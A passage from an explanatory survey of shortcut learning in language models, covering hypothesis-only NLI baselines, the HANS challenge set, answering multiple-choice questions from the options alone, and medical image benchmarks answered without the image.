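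Such clusters could be an artefact of scoring answers as either right or wrong. Zhao and colleagues checked this using the loss, a continuous measure based on the probability a model gives to the correct words, and still found two groups. They also found two groups among 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, after resetting part of each copy's last layer and training the copies further on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. However, the low-scoring copies had failed to learn the answer format, which is a different fault from using a shortcut.

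### Pretraining on ordinary text

Most language models are trained on a large amount of ordinary text before they are trained on a particular task, a stage called pretraining. In *Coloring the Blank Slate*, Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022) gave four pretrained transformers further training on ambiguous questions. On questions where the two rules conflict, T5 chose the right first word 87% of the time, its multilingual version mT5 99%, BART 96% and its multilingual version mBART 59%. An LSTM and a small transformer without pretraining chose it 11% and 7% of the time. All six models had scored at least 95% on the ordinary test.

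The pretrained models were also much larger, so the researchers scrambled their learned weights and trained them on the questions again. The scrambled models' best scores at any point were between 40% and 50%. Size alone therefore does not explain the pretrained models' advantage.

Pretraining text might contain the examples that the task leaves out. Mueller and colleagues searched 118 million sentences of mT5's English training text for statements next to their matching questions. They found 13 suitable pairs, all of which fit both rules. From the frequency of relative clauses, they estimated that mT5 had been trained on about two pairs that could distinguish the rules. But this count leaves out questions that appear without a matching statement. A model trained on many well-formed questions might choose the right auxiliary because the resulting question resembles those in its training text.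 Mueller and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it unlikely, partly because the models often moved the right word but still produced an ungrammatical sentence.

The kind of text seems to matter as much as the amount. *How to Plant Trees in LMs* (Mueller and Linzen, 2023) compared small transformers pretrained on different sources. A model trained on five million words of speech to children scored 73% on questions where the two rules conflict, while a model of the same design trained on ten million words of Wikipedia scored 46%. Models trained on Wikipedia passed 50% only with a billion words. Simpler sentences may make the structure easier to learn, although adding the speech to children to 100 million words of Wikipedia did not help.

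Evidence for structure also carries over poorly from one language to another. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with subject-verb agreement. They first trained a transformer on one language, with or without sentences that support the structural rule, and then on English text that lacked such sentences. On pairs of English sentences, where guessing gives 50%, the earlier evidence raised accuracy by 5.5 points when the first language was also English. The gain was 1.7 points for German, 1.0 for Russian and 0.5 for Japanese. When the researchers used English in both stages but gave every word a new code in the second, the benefit disappeared. The model apparently carried over something tied to particular words rather than a general idea of sentence structure.

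## Sentence entailment: word overlap taken for meaning

Researchers studying question formation deliberately left conflicting items out of the training data. Something similar happened by accident in natural language inference datasets with hundreds of thousands of items.

The first sentence of each pair is called the premise and the second the hypothesis, and the three possible answers are "entailment", "contradiction" and "neutral". For instance, the answer is "neutral" if the premise is that someone lives in Carrollton and the hypothesis is that they have a house there. SNLI, the first very large dataset of this kind, appeared in 2015 and has about 550,000 pairs, with captions of Flickr photos as premises. MultiNLI followed with about 425,000 pairs and more varied premises, from sources such as fiction, letters and telephone calls. In both datasets, a worker wrote three hypotheses for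 each premise, one for each answer.

### Answering from the second sentence alone

In 2018, two groups tested partial-input baselines that received only the hypothesis and so should have done no better than always giving the most common answer. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* used a simple classifier based on single words and pairs of neighbouring words, and *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues) used a neural network.

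| Trained on hypotheses only | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 34.3% | 35.4% |
| Word-counting classifier | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| Neural network | 69.0% | 55.5% |

Some words in SNLI hypotheses strongly predict the label. Poliak and colleagues found that "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction, and that 88% of the 108 occurrences of "sleeping" were in contradictions. They also found that 93% of the occurrences of "tall" were in neutral hypotheses and 90% of those of "instrument" were in entailed ones.

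These words probably reflect the ways workers saved effort. Most of the photos show people doing something, and an easy way to contradict a caption about a man playing a guitar is to write that he is asleep. A worker could write an entailed sentence by changing "guitar" to "instrument", and a neutral one by adding that the man is tall. The instructions may have encouraged some of these shortcuts. Their sample premise described two dogs running through a field, and the sample entailment was that there were animals outdoors. "Animal" and "outdoors" are both among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in SNLI.

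These cues can disappear when hypotheses come from another source. *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2018) describes pairs made from right and wrong answers to questions about films, so no worker had to invent a contradiction. In these pairs, negation words no longer marked the false hypotheses, and length had little or no relation to the label.

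A high score without the premise can also have a less worrying cause, because general knowledge is sometimes enough to judge the hypothesis. On one of the ten datasets that Poliak and colleagues tested, their network scored 86.6% from the hypothesis alone, while the best published model that read both sentences scored 80.6%. Many hypotheses in that dataset were statements of this kind, such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient".

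Models that receive both sentences may also rely on the give-away words. In the 2018 work on annotation artifacts, the best of three leading models scored 87.6% on the MultiNLI items that the word-counting classifier got right and 64.1% on the "hard" items that the classifier got wrong. The 64.1% is far above the one in three expected from guessing, so the model was using the premise as well. Some of the gap may exist because the "hard" items are more difficult in other ways.

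*Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports a more reassuring result. The researchers trained BERT and two similar transformers on whole pairs and removed the premises only at test time. All three scored between 35% and 36%, no better than always giving the most common answer. But the models had never seen a missing premise in training, and they may have responded by giving nearly every item the same answer. So the test can't show whether a word like "never" influences them when both sentences are present. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) offers some evidence that it does, reporting that models trained in the standard way on MultiNLI tend to do worst on neutral items with a negation word.

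Word overlap is another cue, visible only when the two sentences are compared. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the other hypotheses. Since the three answers are about equally common, a hypothesis that contains only words from the premise is entailed about 96% of the time.

### The HANS test

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a challenge set to find out whether models treat overlap as entailment. They called it HANS, for "Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems". It targets three shortcuts, each of which leads to the answer "entailment":

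- **Lexical overlap:** a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. This fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
- **Subsequence:** a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. This fails for "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
- **Constituent:** a premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it. This fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

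The researchers wrote ten sentence templates for each shortcut, five for agreeing items and five for conflicting ones, and generated 1,000 items from each template, for a total of 30,000. They chose nouns and verbs that could plausibly go together in either order, which ruled out pairs like "The student read the book" and "The book read the student", where a model could reject the hypothesis as absurd. Some items also depend on which constructions a verb can take. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" doesn't entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model could miss this if its training data contained "believed" only with a simple object. So the researchers used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training data in each of the relevant constructions.

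They trained four models on MultiNLI and counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "not entailed", so chance accuracy is 50%. The last three columns give accuracy on the conflicting items.

| Model | How it handles a sentence | MultiNLI test | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | Words without their order | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | Word by word, with an LSTM | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
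| SPINN | Phrase by phrase, from a parse | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | Transformer | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

The models scored between 93% and 100% on the items where the shortcuts give the right answer. They were therefore answering "entailment" to almost everything, as the shortcuts predict. A single score for all of HANS would have hidden this, because BERT's would have been about 55%, which looks like guessing.

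BERT's results varied widely from one template to another. It got 39% right on items like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", which doesn't entail "The actor saw the doctor". It got 0% right when the hypothesis swapped subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Given sentences like "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", it recognised 49% of the time that the doctor may not have resigned, but never that the lawyer may not have danced.

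HANS is also harder for people than MultiNLI. McCoy and colleagues kept the answers of 95 online participants, who were right 76% of the time. In an earlier study, the same kind of participant was right 92% of the time on MultiNLI. Three linguists averaged 97% on HANS. But the online participants did about equally well on entailed items (75%) and non-entailed ones (77%), so overlap doesn't seem to have caused their mistakes. If the conflicting items were simply too difficult, the models should have been closer to 50% on them.

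### What the training data taught

MultiNLI's training data contains little evidence against the overlap shortcut. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training items that support it and 261 that contradict it, so the shortcut is right on 89% of the items to which it applies. The 261 make up about one in 1,500 of the 392,702 training items. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A network could handle these by learning a second shortcut, that a missing negation means contradiction. That leaves 128 items, about one in 3,000, as clear evidence against relying on overlap.

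MultiNLI's development set could hardly have revealed the problem. If its 9,815 items have the same mix as the training data, only six or seven contradict the overlap shortcut. A model that got them all wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point in average accuracy.

BERT's failures are more likely to come from this training data than from an inability to process grammar. BERT is good at subject-verb agreement, which requires finding the subject, yet it scored 0% on examples where the subject and object were swapped. McCoy and colleagues suggest that BERT had the grammatical information but didn't learn from MultiNLI how to use it for inference. But SPINN did better than DA and ESIM on two of the three shortcuts after training on the same data, which suggests that a model's design also matters.

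### Adding counterexamples

To test this explanation, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new items from the HANS templates to the training data, increasing its size by about 8%. BERT and ESIM then scored close to 100% on every part of HANS, and SPINN scored at least 90%. DA reached only 26% on the conflicting overlap items, as expected of a model that ignores word order. BERT's score on the MultiNLI test hardly changed (from 84.1% to 84.4%), but DA's fell by more than six points and SPINN's by about three.

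These near-perfect scores could mean that the models had learned the templates, so the researchers retrained each model five more times, each time leaving out six of the 30 templates and testing on those six. The table shows some of BERT's results on the omitted templates.

| Left-out template | Correct answer | MultiNLI only | With the other templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators mentioned the artist" → "The artist mentioned the senators" | Not entailed | 0% | 100% |
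| "Unless the senators ran, …" → "The senators ran" | Not entailed | 50% | 100% |
| "Because the banker ran, …" → "The banker ran" | Entailed | 100% | 3% |
| "The authors were supported by the tourists" → "The tourists supported the authors" | Entailed | 100% | 0% |

BERT learned something general about subjects and objects, since it handled swaps without training on them. In the last two rows, however, it replaced one shortcut with another. The added data still contained passive sentences whose hypotheses were not entailed, so BERT apparently learned that a passive premise never entails its hypothesis. It also seems to have rejected nearly every clause introduced by a word like "because" or "unless".

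The gain also partly carried over to a test by other researchers, which uses comparisons such as whether a cat is nastier than a dog. On items where the words overlap but the hypothesis doesn't follow, BERT's accuracy rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. The added examples weakened BERT's reliance on word overlap but did not give it a reliable method of inference.

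### A hundred copies of BERT

The 2019 results came from a single trained copy of each model. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT on MultiNLI. The copies started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the initial weights of the small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples.

| Test items | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
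|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI development set | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, conflicting overlap items | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| of these, subject-object swaps | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| HANS, conflicting subsequence items | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| HANS, conflicting constituent items | 3% | 13% | 24% |

On average, any two copies also gave the same answer to 93.1% of individual MultiNLI items. As with question formation, one can predict almost nothing from the ordinary score about which copies would do better on conflicting items. Here, though, the training data were crowdsourced sentences that nobody had designed to be ambiguous.

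The earlier 0% on subject-object swaps was at the bottom of the range, and a typical copy would have got some of them right. The main finding still holds, because even the best copy was barely above chance on the overlap items and far below chance on the other two kinds.

The copies may fall into two groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites work by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the copies that did relatively well on overlap items and those that failed badly lie in separate "basins". A basin is a region of weights where the training error is low, surrounded by weights where it is higher. Both groups already fit the training data well, so ordinary training may have trouble moving a copy from one group to the other.

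### Early large language models on HANS

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested large language models that had not been trained specifically on MultiNLI on HANS items. Its test, Shortcut Suite, combines 3,000 HANS items for each of the three shortcuts with altered versions of MultiNLI items. All the models are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The table shows the models' accuracy when they answered directly, without worked examples.

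| Model | MultiNLI | HANS, agreeing | Overlap, conflicting | Subsequence, conflicting | Constituent, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86% | 96–97% | 100% | 74% | 80% |
| Gemini-Pro | 76% | 78–89% | 98% | 49% | 47% |
| LLaMA2 70B | 58% | 62–78% | 41% | 54% | 35% |
| LLaMA2 13B | 54% | 96–100% | 42% | 6% | 1% |
| Mistral 7B | 49% | 49–58% | 96% | 74% | 76% |

GPT-4 had no trouble with the overlap items, though it still made errors on the other two kinds. LLaMA2 13B performed much like the models of 2019. Mistral 7B did better on conflicting items than on agreeing ones because it tended to answer "neutral" whatever the sentences were, and HANS counts that as "not entailed". A high score on conflicting items is therefore little evidence of understanding unless the model also does well on the agreeing ones.

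Worked examples in the prompt could make the problem worse. With three examples from MultiNLI, LLaMA2 70B answered "entailment" for nearly every item, scoring at least 99.6% on agreeing items and at most 3.6% on conflicting ones. Asking models to reason step by step usually helped. It raised GPT-4's accuracy on conflicting constituent items from 80% to 94%, but lowered it on subsequence items from 74% to 61%.

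Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts, with or without worked examples in the prompt. Their LLaMA2 results support this only when the prompt contains examples. Without them, the 70B model did about as well as the 7B model on conflicting overlap items and better on the other two kinds. The newer LLaMA3 models fit the claim better, since the 70B version did worse than the 8B version on two of the three kinds. But GPT-4 had the best overall results in the study, so size alone is a poor predictor of shortcut use.

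Another part of the suite tests the negation cue by adding a true but irrelevant phrase, such as "and green is not red", to the end of each hypothesis. The phrase doesn't change the right answer, but GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 54% and it answered "contradiction" more often.

### Finding shortcuts automatically

HANS could only reveal shortcuts that its designers had thought of. In *UNMASK* (August 2026), Ravuru and Srivastava described a way to automate the search for shortcuts. They applied it to BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining, both trained on MultiNLI.

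The first step is to propose patterns and the code to detect them. GPT-4o was given 5,000 training items without their answers and produced 625 suggestions. Removing near-duplicates and suggestions with faulty code left 172.

In the second step, the program calculates an odds ratio for each pairing of a pattern with an answer. This is the odds of that answer when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. The program keeps associations that are strong enough, pass a significance test corrected for the large number of comparisons, and reappear in items set aside for checking. Further filtering and ranking left ten patterns.

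The third step tests whether the model being tested depends on each pattern. The program first checks whether the model gives the associated answer too often on items that have the pattern but a different correct answer. GPT-4o then rewrites items to remove the pattern without changing the relation between the sentences. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model independently works out the answer to check that it hasn't changed. If the tested model relies on the pattern, the edit should lower the probability it gives to the associated answer. Ravuru and Srivastava counted a pattern as confirmed if the average drop was statistically significant and greater than three percentage points.

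| Pattern | Associated answer | Odds ratio | Average fall in probability | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half the words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | 13.2 points | Both models |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 points | Both models |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 points | Both models |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 6.8 points | BERT only |
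| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 points | Neither |

The edits confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The first row may explain how the models learned the overlap shortcut even though complete overlap is so rare in MultiNLI. Partial overlap, which the pattern defines as sharing more than half the words, is common and occurs in 39% of entailed items in the sample.

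The last row has the highest odds ratio of the ten. Ravuru and Srivastava take its failure as evidence that a model need not use a strong pattern in the data. That is true in principle, but this case supports it only weakly. The average fall was almost as large as the one for negation words, but the test had only 27 edited items, compared with 421 for negation words. By the paper's own estimate, a test of that size had about a one in three chance of detecting such an effect.

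The size of the falls is also uncertain, because an edit that removes shared words changes other things about a sentence, and the program often removes several patterns at once. A human reviewer judged that 45 of 50 edited inference items clearly kept their original answer. The other five had drifted slightly towards neutral, which would lower the probability of the original answer even in a model that used no shortcuts. However, the method doesn't confirm every pattern it tests. In film reviews, it found words such as "excellent" that strongly predict a positive label, but none of the 13 patterns it could test passed the editing step.

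Finally, Ravuru and Srivastava used the confirmed patterns to retrain the models. Their most successful method for BERT was a version of "product of experts", which pairs the main model with a simple one that sees only the surface patterns. Training combines the two models' predictions, so the main model improves the result less by learning what the patterns already predict. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses a hypothesis-only model, the 2018 diagnostic, as the simple model.

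With this method, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose by 12.58 points, from 52.41% to 64.99%, while its MultiNLI score fell by no more than 1.2 points. The overall HANS figure understates the change on conflicting items:

| Conflicting items | BERT before | BERT after |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 9.5% | 55.5% |
| Subsequence | 1.4% | 19.3% |
| Constituent | 5.3% | 34.7% |

BERT still got most subsequence and constituent items wrong. Half of HANS is agreeing items, so the figures also imply that accuracy on those items fell from about 99% to 93%, although the paper reports it as above 97%. Each figure is an average of only three training runs, and the 55.5% has a standard deviation of 18.5 points. RoBERTa started much higher, at 74.5% on all of HANS, and gained 4.1 points.

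## Multiple-choice tests answered from the options alone

Hypothesis-only classifiers worked because people wrote the second sentences in predictable ways. Multiple-choice tests have the same weakness, because someone has to write the wrong options, and these can differ from the right one in ways unrelated to the question.

### An argument test and the word "not"

Each item in the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task contains a claim, a reason for it and two statements called warrants. The model has to pick the warrant that connects the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is "Other search engines don't redirect to Google", and the wrong one is "All other search engines redirect to Google".

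In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) trained BERT on this task 20 times. The best run scored 77%, three points below the average for untrained people, and the median run scored 71%. These scores seemed too high, because many items require knowledge of the world that the 1,210 training items don't supply.

Niven and Kao looked for words that helped predict the right answer and measured each word's coverage and productivity. Coverage is the share of items in which the word appears in one warrant but not the other. Productivity is the share of those items in which the word is in the right warrant. For "not", coverage was 64% and productivity 61%. A program that picked the warrant with "not" when only one contained it, and guessed otherwise, would score about 57% (0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5). On the test items alone it would score only about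 52%, because "not" was a weaker cue there. So "not" can't explain BERT's 77% by itself. Niven and Kao also found other cues, such as "is", "do" and "cannot", and BERT depended less on "not" than simpler models did.

Niven and Kao then trained BERT on parts of each item. With the warrants alone, its best run scored 71%. Adding the reason raised this to 75%, and adding the claim instead raised it to 73%. Niven and Kao add the two gains to account for the six-point gap between 71% and BERT's best score on the full items, 77%, and conclude that surface cues explain the whole score. This sum is weak evidence because it uses the best of 20 runs. The median score fell from 68% with the warrants alone to 57% when the reason was added, and to 50% when the claim was added instead.

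The mirrored items are better evidence because no word in the warrants can predict the answer. Each wrong warrant supports the opposite claim, so the researchers could negate the claim and swap the right and wrong answers. For example, when the claim is changed to say that Google is a harmful monopoly, the right warrant becomes that all other search engines redirect to it. A test with both versions uses every warrant once as the right answer and once as the wrong one, so a model that ignores the claim scores exactly 50%.

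On this test, BERT's best run scored 53% and its median run just over 50%, which suggests that it mostly chose between the warrants without regard to the claim. The negated claims may have been unfamiliar to a model trained on the original items, but that alone would not explain scores this low. If BERT had kept its 71% accuracy on the original half and guessed on the rest, it would have scored about 60%.

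### Exams without the questions

Large language models can also beat chance without seeing the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) showed four open models only the options from three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible way to continue a passage). In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, the model scored significantly higher than it would have by always choosing the most common answer letter. LLaMA-2 70B had the largest gain, scoring 58.5% on HellaSwag, 33 points above that baseline. People wrote HellaSwag's right answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so an option's style may reveal whether it is right.

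In one check for memorised answers, the researchers gave the models each question with four identical copies of the right answer, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. The models did little or no better than the baseline. However, this check would miss a model that remembered the wording of an answer but not its letter.

A model might also infer the question from the options. When the researchers had the models write a question to fit the options and then answer it, the models did about as well on ARC and MMLU as when they answered from the options alone. The researchers also examined 43 ARC cases in which LLaMA-2 wrote an answerable question and picked the right option. In 42% of these cases, LLaMA-2's question had the same meaning as the original.

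Newer models are better at answering from the options alone. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 models this way, and GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC. They also read 180 samples of written reasoning from three of the models. Some was shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, rejected options that were false regardless of the question, or guessed the question. When a model guessed a question and got the answer right, its guess matched the original 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it got the answer wrong. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, though these samples passed three standard checks.

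Balepur and colleagues argue that success without seeing the question is not always a flaw, because reconstructing the question from the options takes knowledge and reasoning of the kind the exam should test. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) treats such success as a shortcut, and as a basic limitation of tests in which the model chooses an answer instead of producing one. It proposes removing the options and having a second model compare the first model's answer with a reference answer. This changes the rankings of several models, but producing an answer is a different skill from recognising one, so the new rankings don't show how much the old ones depended on shortcuts.

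The estimated size of the problem depends heavily on whether inferring the question from the options counts as a shortcut. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) counts an item as having a shortcut only if models solve it from the options alone and guess the question incorrectly. For TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, this criterion cut the share of suspect items from 83% to 6%. The share was 12% for MMLU and 31% for HellaSwag. Removing these items from all 12 benchmarks in the study left the ranking of ten models unchanged. But a model can also guess a question correctly because it has seen it before, and the same audit found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online. The 6% may therefore leave out many items that models solved from memory.

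A model that reconstructs a question from the options and answers it has shown real ability, but the item has not tested whether the model can understand the question as written. Neither result shows what models do when they have the question. On ARC and MMLU, the 12 newer models did much better with the question than without it, so they were not relying on the options alone.

Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, measured how much the options help when the model also sees the question. They took several questions about the same passage or topic, combined their options into one list, and had the model match each question to its answer. This should lower the score of a model that relies on eliminating a few weak options, but not the score of one that knows the answers.

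| Model | Long passages: separate | Long passages: pooled | Graduate science: separate | Graduate science: pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5% | 92.3% | 88.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 80.8% | 66.9% | 35.7% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4% | 46.7% | 31.6% | 23.4% |

The loss came from the plausible wrong options, not from the length of the 20-option list. When the researchers kept the list the same length but replaced every wrong option with a right answer from an unrelated group, all 11 text models did at least as well on the long passages as they had with separate questions. However, more plausible options also make a test harder for someone who half knows the answer, so the loss could reflect partial knowledge rather than reliance on surface patterns.

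### Longer options

In *Stress Testing Generalization*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) changed the length of the options without changing the question. They used GPT-4o to lengthen either the right option or one wrong option, for example by adding a remark about art and cuisine to "Paris". The table shows some of the MMLU results, all for models that are now old.

| Model | Original | Right option longer | One wrong option longer |
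|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.3% | 89.0% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.5% | 85.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.4% | 94.1% | 75.6% |
| GPT-4o | 85.2% | 89.7% | 83.3% |

Compared with the original questions, lengthening the right option raised the smallest model's score by 29 points, to 89, and lengthening a wrong option lowered it by 24, to 36. The paper's abstract combines these two separate changes into a single drop from 89 to 36.

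The added words might have given the answer away. GPT-4o had the correct answer when it rewrote the options, although it was instructed not to include hints. A manual check of 100 rewritten items found a problem in only one. In a separate test, however, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose to 84.0% when the right option had more than 20 words, but fell only to 61.6% when a wrong option was that long. If the model were simply favoring long options, one would expect a larger fall, so the longer right options may also have contained useful information.

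In another test, the researchers lengthened all three wrong options. A preference for length alone should have lowered the scores, but GPT-4o's barely changed (85.6%), Llama 3.1 8B's fell by less than a point, and Llama 3.1 70B's rose from 78.8% to 82.4%. The models may partly favor whichever option looks different from the rest.

### "None of the other answers"

In a study of 16 models, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, replaced the right option with "None of the other answers", which then became the right answer. They used MMLU and a private set of Spanish university-entrance questions, each in English and Spanish. Accuracy fell by between 10% and 93%. These are shares of the original score, not percentage points. The 2025 version of the study, *None of the Others*, gives the scores of each model, including these for MMLU in English:

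| Model | Original | Right option replaced | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 17% |
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 53% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78% | 30% | 62% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 86% |

The researchers take the drops as a sign that models had relied on memory, since the new right option shares no wording with anything the models have read about the question. The average drop was also larger on MMLU (57%) than on the private questions (50%), which models are less likely to have seen. However, some of the private questions have only three options, which leaves fewer to reject.

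The new questions are also harder because a model has to reject every wrong option, whereas it can answer an ordinary question by recognising the right one. Suppose a student who has never seen the questions can reject any given wrong option 90% of the time. If the three decisions are independent, the student will reject all three only 73% of the time (0.9³). The study had no human participants whose results could show how much of the fall the added difficulty might explain.

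Some models also seem to avoid the phrase "none of the others". GPT-3.5 scored 9%, well below the 25% it would get by guessing. Sánchez Salido and colleagues point out that exams often include this phrase as a wrong answer. Avoiding it is a different shortcut from remembering the answer to a particular question.

Separating these explanations also requires questions on which "none" is available but wrong. In a test on long passages, Eltahir and colleagues offered "none of these" as an option on every question and removed the right answer from two questions in five. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrongly chose another option on 10% of the questions with the right answer removed, and wrongly chose "none" on 18% of the others. For Gemma 3 12B, the figures were 56% and 15%. Gemini, the stronger model, doesn't avoid "none", and if anything chooses it too readily.

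The wording of the test also affects the results. When the options were pooled and the note that a question might have no answer appeared only in the instructions, Gemma 3 12B answered 97% of the unanswerable questions.

### Moving the right answer

Researchers can also change the order of the options. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a team at Microsoft did this with 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), each with an image and five options. Without the image, shuffling lowered GPT-5's score from 37.7% to 32.0%, or ten fewer correct answers. With the image, the score rose from 66.3% to 70.9%, or eight more. Either change could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 showed the same pattern, but o4-mini's score without the image did not change.

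Randomly shuffling the options is also a poor way to detect a preference for one position. The right answers in this set were spread about evenly over the five positions, so a model that always chose the first option would score about 20% before and after shuffling. A real fall in score would suggest that the model had learned where the answer to a particular question appears. To detect a general preference, researchers can use CircularEval, which Eltahir and colleagues describe. It moves the options through every position and counts an item as right only if the model answers correctly each time, so a model that always chooses the first option scores zero. But the method also penalises ordinary inconsistency, and it cuts the chance of getting a four-option question right by guessing from 1 in 4 to 1 in 256.

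### Medical questions without the image

Some exam questions ask about an X-ray, a scan or a photograph. Gu and colleagues removed the images from questions in the NEJM and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA).

| Questions | GPT-5 with image | GPT-5 without | GPT-4o with image | GPT-4o without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAMA (1,141) | 86.6% | 82.9% | 69.9% | 68.9% |
| NEJM (743) | 80.9% | 67.6% | 66.9% | 37.3% |
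| NEJM, image essential (175) | 66.3% | 37.7% | 46.3% | 3.4% |

The small loss on JAMA doesn't necessarily involve a shortcut, because clinicians who reviewed the benchmarks judged that most of its questions could be answered from the text alone. The last row contains only questions that clinicians agreed needed the image, so a model without it should score about 20%, but GPT-5 scored much higher. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% because it often declined to answer, which is sensible when the image is missing.

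GPT-5's advantage seems to have come from the options. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, its score without the image fell to 20.0%, exactly chance. With the image, the same change made the questions easier and raised its score to 90.9%. The original wrong options may have given clues about the kind of condition in the picture, or GPT-5 may have recognised the whole set of options from questions published online.

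*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found the same thing on a wider range of tests. It tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro on six benchmarks, three of them medical. Without images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. That figure overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. On one medical benchmark with five options, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with images and 43.9% without, so it kept 67% of its score. After subtracting the 20% expected from guessing from both scores, it kept 52%.

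They also trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions it beat all the leading image models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The comparison favours the small model, which was trained on more than half a million questions of the same kind. But the result shows that the questions and options contain enough patterns for a very high score.

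The wording of the prompt also affects the score here. GPT-5.1 scored lower when researchers told it that the image was missing and that it should guess than when they left the image out without saying so. A benchmark designer who removes the questions that models answer correctly when told to guess may therefore leave in many that they can answer without the image.

Asadi and colleagues instead removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each of three benchmarks. On the microscope-image benchmark, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is below chance. But this filter keeps only questions the model got wrong from the text alone. It also removes questions the model guessed correctly by luck and probably many of the easier ones, so the low score doesn't mean that GPT-5.1 can hardly read such images.

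Swapping the image is a more direct test than removing it. Gu and colleagues chose 40 NEJM questions and replaced each image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. A model that ignored the image would have kept its old answers and scored close to zero, so both models must have used the new images on many questions. The researchers acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to interpret. The accuracy figures also don't separate errors that repeated the old answer, which would suggest a shortcut, from new mistakes. With only 40 questions, the margin of error on GPT-5's second score is about 15 percentage points.

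Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked models 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, then swapped each X-ray for one with the opposite answer to see whether the models kept their original answers. One model answered "yes" whatever the image. Another changed its answers, but not in line with the new images. Four others did use the image, but kept about half of the answers they had originally got right. A model that read every image correctly would keep none of those answers, and one that ignored the images would keep them all. But a model that could read the original X-rays and had to guess on the new ones would also keep about half, so this figure alone can't distinguish reliance on the text from difficulty with the images.

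## School maths problems with changed numbers and irrelevant facts

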